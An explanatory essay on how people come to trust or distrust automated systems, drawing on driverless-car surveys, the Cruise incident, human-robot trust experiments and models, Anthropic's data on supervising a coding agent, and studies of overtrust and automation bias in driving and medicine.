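Many people say they are wary because the evidence is thin. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports that more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the insurer Allianz in Britain and mainland Europe thought the technology was too new and untested. Opinion also partly follows the evidence. Michelle Neiss, of the polling firm DHM Research, reports that Americans are most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits are low and least comfortable in snow or ice. Their concern about snow has some basis, since Waymo's record comes mostly from cities with little of it.

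Someone who asks only for good evidence may in effect be asking for a very safe car. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, a distance over which human drivers would cause about three. A car whose death rate is r times the human rate has a chance of e⁻³ʳ of passing. An 80% chance requires an r of about 0.074, which means the car must be more than thirteen times as safe as human drivers. A person who insists on this test and doesn't want to wait for a longer one therefore needs the car to be much safer than human drivers, even if she holds machines and people to the same standard.

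This can't easily explain the results of Liu, Yang and Xu, because their participants read the risk level as part of the scenario, though they might not have believed it. Disbelief may also have affected an American poll reported in CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem*, in which 42% said they would still refuse a self-driving taxi if assured that it was 100% safe. Some of them must have had other reasons for refusing, but others may have reasonably doubted the assurance.

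High standards also lead to more deaths if they delay a safer technology. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) simulated American road deaths under different policies and found that allowing driverless cars on the roads when they were 10% safer than human drivers generally saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. This is an argument about policy, but a person who turns down a ride loses little and may still think the cars should be allowed.

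Fairness is another reason to ask for more than a lower death toll. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but more pedestrians would die, even though they get none of the convenience. Nothing in Waymo's record suggests such a shift, and the company reports large falls in pedestrian injuries too, but an overall percentage reduction would not rule it out.

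The harms people fear can be economic as well as physical. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 US adults, of whom about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Those answers date from 2021, but in the YouGov poll of May 2026, 59% chose job losses for drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. These worries are about who loses out from the technology, so crash statistics can't resolve them, and they can still make a person uncomfortable in the car.

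### What Cruise left out

An outsider who reads a company's crash record has to trust the company as well as the car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet.

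Cruise employees met officials the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had meant the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud, but that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive officials at the meetings.

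California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a month later.

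The crash alone is weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars hurt people, because it was a rare event that a human driver started. The omission is more informative because it casts doubt on everything else Cruise reported. If a company claims that its cars injure people a quarter as often as human drivers do, but an outsider suspects that it reports only half of its injuries, she should treat the cars as twice as safe, not four times. Someone who asks for a fourfold margin may therefore want only a small real improvement and be adding the rest to allow for dishonesty.

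It would be a mistake to hold Cruise's conduct against Waymo to the same degree, since Waymo is a different company and the IIHS has checked part of its record. But that check also relied on crash reports that the company filed. Public opinion seems to favour stricter reporting. In a poll of three Texas cities by SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on autonomous vehicles, between 80% and 83% wanted companies to report every collision, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. (Polls by campaigning groups deserve some suspicion too.)

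### Speed, distance and predictability

Most people who meet an autonomous machine know nothing about its record and judge it by how it moves. According to ITS Digest, the research firm J.D. Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023. Some thought robotaxis drove worse than people, and they mentioned abrupt and unnecessary stopping. Such stops may be harmless, but a passenger can't tell whether the car has detected something or made a mistake.

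Roboticists have studied the effect of movement more closely in factories, where people work beside robot arms. In *Assessment of operator stress induced by robot collaboration in assembly*, Arai, Kato and Fujita (2010) measured the strain on people working near a moving arm from changes in their skin's electrical potential. They recommended keeping the arm about two metres away and its speed below about half a metre per second, and found that warning the operator before the arm moved helped.

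Two metres is too far for a person and a robot who share a bench. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, had each participant do a shared task with two versions of the same robot. One version took the shortest path to its target. The other predicted where the person was about to reach and planned its path around that space. With the second version, people

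- kept 15.1% more distance from the robot,
- moved at the same time as the robot 19.9% more, and
- finished the task 5.57% faster.

Participants also said in questionnaires that they felt safer and more comfortable. The robot gave people more room without slowing them down, because they and the robot got in each other's way less. The experiment cannot show whether people felt safer because the robot was further away or because it seemed to anticipate them, since the planner changed both.

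*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that could both be called predictability. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer would expect once she knows the robot's goal, and legible if she can work out the goal early by watching the movement. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. A straight path is predictable, but for most of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. A path that swings wide towards the left-hand cup looks odd but is legible, because it rules out the other cup almost at once.

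### Stopping for a pedestrian

A car that brakes for a pedestrian faces a similar choice. A car moving at speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a if it brakes at a constant rate a. At 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), it needs 12 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and 36 metres if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s². Suppose the car is 36 metres from its stopping line and has already detected a pedestrian waiting at the crossing. It can brake gently at once, or continue at the same speed for two seconds and then brake hard.

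| Time | Gentle stop: speed and distance left | Hard stop: speed and distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m/s, 36 m | 12 m/s, 36 m |
| 2 s | 8 m/s, 16 m | 12 m/s, 12 m |
| 3 s | 6 m/s, 9 m | 6 m/s, 3 m |
| 4 s | 4 m/s, 4 m | stopped |
| 6 s | stopped | stopped |

Both cars stop at the line, so both would meet a requirement to always stop short of pedestrians. But after two seconds, the gentle car has lost a third of its speed, while the other is still at full speed, one second from the line. To the pedestrian, the second car looks just like one that hasn't detected her.

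She would be right to prefer the gentle car even if how the braking looked didn't matter. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the late braker needs 18 metres but has 12, and crosses the line at about 7 m/s. The gentle car never needs more than 2 m/s², so it stops as planned. It also gives any driver behind it more time to react.

But gentle braking is harder to notice. In *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication tool between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Ackermann and colleagues (2019) showed people videos of approaching cars and found that they recognised strong braking sooner after it began. If a pedestrian takes two seconds to notice the gentle braking and half a second to notice the hard braking, the gentle car's two-second head start shrinks to half a second. A designer could recover some of the lost time by making the car brake a little more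 firmly at the start and ease off later.

Whether a gentle stop delays the pedestrian depends on when she starts to cross. If she waits until the car has stopped completely, she waits two seconds longer than she would with a hard stop. If she sets off one second after the braking begins and needs four seconds to cross, she finishes sooner with the gentle stop. She is clear of the car after five seconds, while it is still rolling at 2 m/s. With the hard stop, the braking begins two seconds later, so she is clear after seven seconds, when the car has already been standing for three.

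A two-second delay hardly matters to anyone else on a quiet road, but where a car passes every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, it means roughly one fewer car gets through. One such stop a minute would reduce traffic by about 60 cars an hour, or 3%.

Braking gently adds more delay where the car cannot see far. If parked vans hide the pavement until the car is 12 metres from a possible pedestrian, it can be sure of a gentle stop only by driving at 7 m/s or less. A hundred metres of such parking would then take about 14 seconds instead of 8. Some people would find that tiresome, and 27% of respondents to the Cox survey already thought that a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant. A designer can avoid most of the delay by having the car brake gently for pedestrians it sees early and hard for those it sees late. The car will then brake hard for someone who steps out from behind a van, and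 that person may well find it frightening.

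## How does trust change as people use a system?

People may trust or distrust a machine before they use it, and using it can change their minds. Most research misses this change because, as Guo and Yang (2020) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, researchers usually measure trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people may give the same answer even though one trusts the machine more every day and the other trusts it less.

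### What people bring and what they learn

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) presents a model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how risky the task is, how busy the person is and how confident they feel. Learned trust comes from experience, including the system's reputation and their use of similar systems.

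A driver who is generally wary of machines may use lane-keeping on an empty motorway but switch it off at roadworks. Over several months she may come to use it there too, and only this last change is learned. A researcher who questioned her once on the motorway and once at the roadworks could easily mistake a change of situation for a loss of trust.

People can form opinions about a system from very little information. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) described 16 invented products in pairs, including an overnight driverless bus, and asked more than 450 people which of each pair they would trust more. They wrote almost 3,000 explanations of their choices. One woman disliked the idea of a system collecting her data but expected the data to make it more accurate. Some people also responded to the wording of the descriptions, which Inie varied from technical to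 hyped. The survey is better evidence of people's reasons than of how much they trusted the products, because they only had to choose one from each pair.

Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people started out expecting automation to be perfect, which could lead them to stop using it once they saw it make mistakes.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on learned trust used a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. Operators had to heat a liquid enough to make it safe without spoiling it, and they could control the pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The experimenters introduced faults and asked the operators how much they trusted the equipment.

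John Lee (1992) reported four of these experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Transient and continuous faults both affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which they appeared. Lee and See later summarised that trust falls and then recovers after a transient fault, but keeps falling during a continuous fault until operators understand it and learn to work around it. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too little can set it higher, so she may trust it more than a pump whose errors she can't predict.

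Operators tended to use manual control instead of the automatic controllers when they had more confidence in themselves than trust in the automation. John Lee's statistical model, which used trust, self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which Hoff and Bashir would call dispositional. But almost any model fits better with a separate bias for each person, so these percentages overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves.

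Self-confidence also affects how people respond to a system's errors. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers in the familiar city had more confidence in their own knowledge of the roads.

Operators can be slow to give up manual control even when it is going badly. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied what operators did before severe accidents in a simulated plant. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few operators switched to automatic control. The rest kept manual control even when this led to catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but they had little choice.

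An operator who has taken manual control also has fewer chances to regain trust in the automation, because she can't see how well an automatic pump controller works while it is switched off. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust did not fully recover in some experiments after the automation became more reliable.

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators judged the automation mainly by how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even an error with no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of that component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

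Muir and Moray also reported that trust develops in stages. Operators first trusted a machine on faith, then because it seemed dependable, and finally because they could predict what it would do. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found instead that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Their participants also used automatic control more than manual, unlike the original operators. We can't tell from the replication whether the original finding was a fluke or whether people approach machines differently after 25 more years of living with them.

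Researchers disagree about what trust is based on at each stage, but they agree more widely that errors reduce it. In experiments with the pasteurisation plant and a driving simulator, Jieun Lee found that users regained trust after a fault if the machine then ran without errors. The type of fault made relatively little difference. But the samples were small, and one of the plant experiments had only 12 participants, all male students.

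### Which factors matter most?

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also suggest that performance influences trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and the factors researchers had measured. In experiments, where researchers deliberately varied a factor, trust differed by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The robot's performance and attributes contributed most to trust, and the environment had only a moderate effect.

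A correlation of 0.26 means a typical factor accounts for about 7% of the variation in trust. A difference of 0.71 standard deviations is easier to notice. If we pick one person at random from each of two groups that differ this much, the person from the more trusting group will have higher trust about 69% of the time. Experiments may show larger effects partly because researchers choose conditions that differ sharply, such as a robot that works and one that often fails.

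*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combines studies of whether people trust an AI system more when it can explain itself. The correlation was positive and statistically significant, but results varied so much between studies that the analysis had to use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Designers therefore can't assume that the average applies to their own system. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations make trust more accurate, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer might increase trust too.

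### Counting successes and failures

Meta-analyses mostly combine one-off measurements, so they say little about how trust rises and falls over time. A simple model can describe this. Let *a* stand for a person's good experiences with a system and *b* for her bad ones, each weighted by how much it affects her. Her trust is then

trust = a / (a + b)

which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose she starts with a = 2 and b = 1, every success adds 1 to *a*, and every failure adds 3 to *b*. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.)

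| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 successes | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 failure | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 27 more successes | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| A second failure | 36 | 7 | 0.84 |

One failure erases nearly all the trust she gained from seven successes, and she needs 27 more successes to get back to 0.90. The second failure lowers her trust less because she has more experience with the system by then, but she would still need another 27 successes to recover, since trust of 0.90 requires *a* to be nine times *b*. To keep her trust around 0.90 in the long run, the system has to succeed about 27 times out of 28.

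A success can change a user's trust more than a failure does. If a = 2 and b = 10, her trust is 0.17. One more success raises it by 0.06, while one more failure lowers it by only 0.03, because she already expects the system to fail and learns little from another failure.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. Write w_s for the weight of a success and w_f for the weight of a failure, and suppose the system succeeds with probability r each time. After n uses, successes have added about n·r·w_s to *a* and failures about n·(1 − r)·w_f to *b*. When n is large, the starting values hardly matter and trust approaches

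r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, her trust in a system that succeeds 90% of the time approaches 0.75. With equal weights, it would approach 0.90. If we read trust as her estimate of how often the system succeeds, her estimate stays too low permanently. But she might have a good reason to count failures more heavily, for instance if one failure harms her more than one success helps her.

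According to the formula, the effect of first impressions eventually fades, but only if the person keeps using the system. Suppose she stops when her trust falls below 0.5. If the failure comes after seven successes, her trust drops to 0.69 and she continues. If it comes on the first use, her trust drops to 2/6, or 0.33, and she never sees the seven successes that would have followed. Two people with the same disposition can end up with very different levels of trust in the same system because one of them was unlucky at the start.

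### How well the model fits people

Guo and Yang tested a model of this type on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones. Each participant steered the drones with a joystick and checked their images for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. An automatic detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, helped participants find threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

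To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these to fit that person's ratings in the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes. The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for a time-series model from Lee and Moray's work and 0.139 for a model called Optimo. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Optimo, since Guo and Yang adapted it to leave out people's behaviour, such as when they intervened.

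Part of the model's accuracy also comes from repeatedly asking people how much they trust the drones. The error was 0.059 when the model received every second rating and 0.085 when it received only every twenty-fifth. Guo and Yang didn't compare their model with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that a person's trust hasn't changed since her last rating. Most participants' trust stabilized over the trials, so that assumption might have predicted their trust well too.

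The model failed for two groups of people. Four participants, whom Guo and Yang call disbelievers, reported very low trust almost throughout. Others, whom they call oscillators, kept changing their ratings sharply. The model can't easily reproduce these swings, because each new experience moves its prediction less than the one before. Both groups may differ from the other participants in disposition, but the experiment didn't test this.

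The experiment was also simpler than most real use. It lasted about an hour, and the model assumes that the system's performance never changes and that the user learns immediately whether the system succeeded. When a car brakes suddenly, a passenger often can't tell right away whether it was correct to do so.

After thousands of successes, one failure hardly changes the model's prediction. This is a problem when the system itself has changed, for example if a software update caused the failure and more are likely. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) lets old experiences fade. One simple way to do this is to multiply both *a* and *b* by 0.9 before adding each new experience. After a long run of successes, *a* then levels off at 10 and *b* is close to zero. A failure with weight 3 cuts trust to 0.75 however long the run was, and ten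 successes bring it back to 0.90.

In Wen and Mounir's model, forgetting makes people more sensitive to a new fault but also quicker to forgive it. They tested the model only on simulated interactions between drivers and automation, so we don't yet know whether real drivers behave this way.

Another simplification is to give every failure the same weight. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can step in. Its model allows each outcome to have its own effect on trust, so a robot that fumbles a wine glass can lose more trust than one that fumbles a plastic bottle. (A robot can then use its estimate of the person's trust to plan which object to pick up.)

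People also adjust their trust based on what others tell them. *TIP* (2023) models a person who revises her trust in a robot when a teammate reports how much he trusts it. The model assumes that teammates report honestly, but they may be dishonest or mistaken. Lee and See mention an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

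### Apologies, explanations and promises

Regaining trust through good performance alone can take a long time, so designers have tried to speed it up by having the machine say something. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested this with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. After guiding them badly, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave them extra reasons to trust it. None of these worked immediately after the mistake, but all of them could work if the robot waited until it was asking people to trust it again.

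The delay may help because people hear the message when they have a decision to make. Or they may just do what the last message suggests, especially in an emergency. Following a robot out of a building shows that people rely on it, which is only indirect evidence that they trust it again.

Trust seems harder to repair when a system keeps making mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes and respond with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these responses ever fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. The counting model would predict this, since a promise followed by another failure gives people no new successes to count.

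Unlike an apology, an explanation can help the user predict when a failure is likely to happen again. Suppose a delivery robot stops because tape is covering its sensor, and tells the user so. If she removes the tape, she has good reason to discount the failure. If the robot instead says that it struggles in bright sunlight, she should trust it less on sunny days but no less at night. If an apology restores her trust but the robot hasn't changed, she may trust it too much.

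### What users of software agents do

Laboratory experiments seldom last more than a few days, but companies that run software agents can observe people for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running code. By default, the agent asks users to approve each action, but they can set it to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

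Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting. Others may have stopped using the product. The data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day, which is hardly typical.

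Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If the 20 are three times as likely to keep using the product, they will make up 43% of those who remain. The rate of automatic approval would have more than doubled although no one's trust had changed. Anthropic could check whether this is happening by following the same users over time.

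Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, or stretches of work by the agent, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, interprets this as experienced users not intervening much more often. That is fair in absolute terms, since the difference is four percentage points, but the rate nearly doubled.

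Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users trust the agent to a limited degree and keep watching it, whereas Muir and Moray's operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. But interruptions don't measure how closely someone is watching. A user could look at the screen half as often and still interrupt more if she gives the agent harder tasks and it makes more mistakes.

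Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic used Claude itself to sort the interruptions, and for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand.

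The study also has evidence that people rely on agents more when supervision is inconvenient. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. The drop is more likely to be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, a reason Anthropic also gives, than because people trust agents more with harder work.

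The link between trust and performance is clearer among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This drop is consistent with good results building trust, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes also needs fewer corrections, even if its users' trust hasn't changed.

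Programmers can easily let an agent work alone because they can test the code and usually undo a bad change. A programmer who can reverse every mistake risks little by approving everything, so her behaviour may show only that she finds it easier to check the work afterwards. Researchers would learn more about trust by observing the same users after an agent had made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as deleting data without a backup. If the users went back to approving each action and then gradually stopped again, their behaviour would look much more like trust lost and regained.

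## How well does trust match what a system can do?

Experience with a system changes how much people trust it, but their trust doesn't always come to match what the system can do. To find a mismatch, researchers need to know how well the system works in a given situation and observe whether people rely on it there.

### Following a lost robot

Robinette and colleagues, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it get lost. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher. It led volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*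 Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by.

The team also tested other failures on 16 more people. In some trials, an experimenter told the volunteer that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come. Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it must all have been in the smaller trials.

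This is good evidence that people will rely on a robot they have just seen fail, but weaker evidence of how much they trusted it. Even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that got lost earlier, the true rate could be as low as 79%. Everyone who had seen the robot do well also followed it, so the experiment can't show whether its mistakes lowered trust without changing what people did. People also had some reason to follow it. The way back was full of smoke, the robot pointed to a real exit, and a robot built for emergencies might be better at handling them than at finding conference rooms. Following it towards the dark room is harder to justify, though few people faced that choice.

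A staged emergency has limits because volunteers know they are in an experiment and may assume nobody would lead them into danger. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, adds that word of a fake fire spreads quickly around a university, so researchers have to finish within a few days. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, also says his laboratory has had mixed success confirming its simulation results with physical robots.

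One of those simulations gave very different results. Remote participants saw a virtual robot either lead them to an exit or direct them on to another robot further along. Some had seen the robot make a mistake earlier, and some saw a crowd running the other way. These are the shares who followed:

| | No mistake, no crowd | Earlier mistake | Opposing crowd | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way | 75% | 60% | 45% | under 12% |
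| Robots direct people in relay | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

If a mistake and a crowd each reduced following by a fixed proportion, 36% of people would have followed the leading robot when both were present, but the actual figure was less than a third of that. A bad record may therefore matter most when people have someone else to follow, and Robinette's volunteers had nobody. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that most people in a simulation went with the crowd. But people at a computer were not exposed to smoke, and Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that time pressure turned their robot into an authority figure. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, described the effects of people's prior attitudes, the kind of emergency and the robot's likeness to a human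 as still speculative.

### Partly automated driving

Drivers face real danger, and many supervise a machine every day. In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two fatal crashes of cars using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise.

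In February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph on a San Antonio motorway hit a Honda standing in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. A car ahead had swerved around the Honda moments earlier, but neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had enough time to react but was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, because he relied too much on the automation. About a week later, another Ford hit stationary cars at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing two people. The NTSB blamed overreliance there too, along with alcohol and probable phone use.

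The San Antonio crash is the better evidence of overtrust, because investigators ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver. A drunk driver might have crashed in any car, and Shepardson reports that Ford made a similar point in its reply. However, people also stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars, so the crash alone doesn't show that automation made the San Antonio driver look away for longer. Researchers would need to compare how often the same drivers look away with the system on and off. Two crashes are also too few to show how common overtrust is. The federal database can't show this either, because it is probably incomplete. The NTSB found that manufacturers don't always learn of such crashes.

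The driver was relying on the car in conditions it probably couldn't handle. The NTSB judged that the Ford's collision avoidance was likely unable to deal with a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night. A camera inside the car was supposed to detect inattention, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. If the alert came after five seconds, a driver could repeatedly look away for four seconds and glance up for half a second without ever triggering it. His eyes would be off the road 89% of the time, and at 75 mph he would travel about 134 metres during each look away. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in the same line of sight.

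### Wrong advice to clinicians

A controlled experiment can show more directly what happens when the machine is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, describe one by Dratsch and colleagues from 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of cancer risk after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This is how often they were correct:

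| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement even when better information is available. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine didn't alert them. Less experienced radiologists made more errors of commission, by accepting risk categories that were too high, but experience made little difference to errors of omission.

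Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018), wrong automated readings of heart traces reduced the accuracy of 15 cardiology fellows from 85% to 42%, and that of 15 other doctors from 86% to 27%. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that false alarms from a detection program influenced nine radiologists looking for brain aneurysms, though the most experienced ones stayed the most accurate. These studies show what doctors may do when a diagnostic program is wrong, but not how often today's programs are wrong. There is no obvious reason why a better program would make doctors more sceptical.

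The percentages don't show that the doctors would have done better without the program. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist is right 65% of the time on her own. Based on the figures in the table, the program's correct advice helps her more than its wrong advice hurts her as long as it is right more than about three-quarters of the time. So a person can be right to use a system even if she sometimes follows wrong advice. She overtrusts it if she follows advice she had good reason to doubt.

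### Ignored alarms and rejected advice

Undertrust attracts less attention, partly because nothing dramatic usually happens when someone turns down good advice, though ignoring an alarm can be dangerous. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. But obeying isn't always right either, since announcements in the same buildings in 2001 told people to go back to their desks.

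A person may also have good reason to doubt an alarm. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every thousand checks, and a detector is right 99% of the time whether or not the hazard is there. In 100,000 checks, it catches 99 of the 100 real hazards and gives 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Someone who ignores the alarm because she expects it to be false may have perfectly calibrated trust in it and still make a bad decision. If responding to a real alarm saves more than about eleven times what a response costs, she should respond every time.

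In the simulated evacuations, even when the robots had made no mistake and no crowd was in sight, a quarter of participants didn't follow one that led the way, and 73% didn't follow robots that directed them in relay. Some may have had a sensible plan of their own. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) counts a refusal as under-reliance only if the person rejects a useful system despite credible evidence that it performs well. He also points out that people sometimes refuse on principle, for instance because they think a human should decide.

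How much people know about AI seems to affect whether they trust it too little or too much. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which 9,000 people identified aircraft with an AI system's help. Those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most struck the best balance. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's overreliance to a little knowledge making them overconfident.

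People who accept advice selectively can waste good advice without appearing to distrust it. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a program in 90%, and she accepts its advice only when it agrees with her. She may feel that she uses the program constantly, but her accuracy stays at 80%. If she always followed the program, she would make ten more correct diagnoses per hundred patients.

### Why good systems are hard to supervise

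Users of a system that seldom fails get little practice in noticing failures. Suppose a driver covers 6,000 miles a year with the automation on and has to correct one of its mistakes every 10,000 miles on average. She has a 55% chance of going a whole year without seeing one. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the chance rises to 94%.

A more reliable system can in principle cause more accidents if drivers pay less attention to it. If a system fails 1,000 times over ten million miles and drivers catch 99% of the failures, they miss 10. If an improved system fails only 100 times over the same distance, but drivers pay less attention and catch only 80%, they miss 20. Attention may not fall this steeply in practice, but an earlier review that Romeo and Conti cite found that users can become more prone to automation bias as a system becomes more accurate.

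Supervision is also tiring, and checking often takes more effort than it seems to be worth. If a radiologist spends three minutes checking each suggestion, and one in a hundred is wrong, she spends five hours checking to find one error. Romeo and Conti report that people accept wrong advice more often when it is hard to verify. They also cite a suggestion by Alami and colleagues that people may rely on a system to save mental effort, which needn't mean they have misjudged how good it is.

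A single reliability figure can mislead even an attentive user. A system used by day nine-tenths of the time might be right 98% of the time by day and 68% at night, which averages to 95%. A driver who has used it mainly in daylight will expect far too much of it after dark. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia may have made this mistake, since hours of watching a system follow a lane and keep its distance from moving traffic would not have shown them that it might miss a stationary car.

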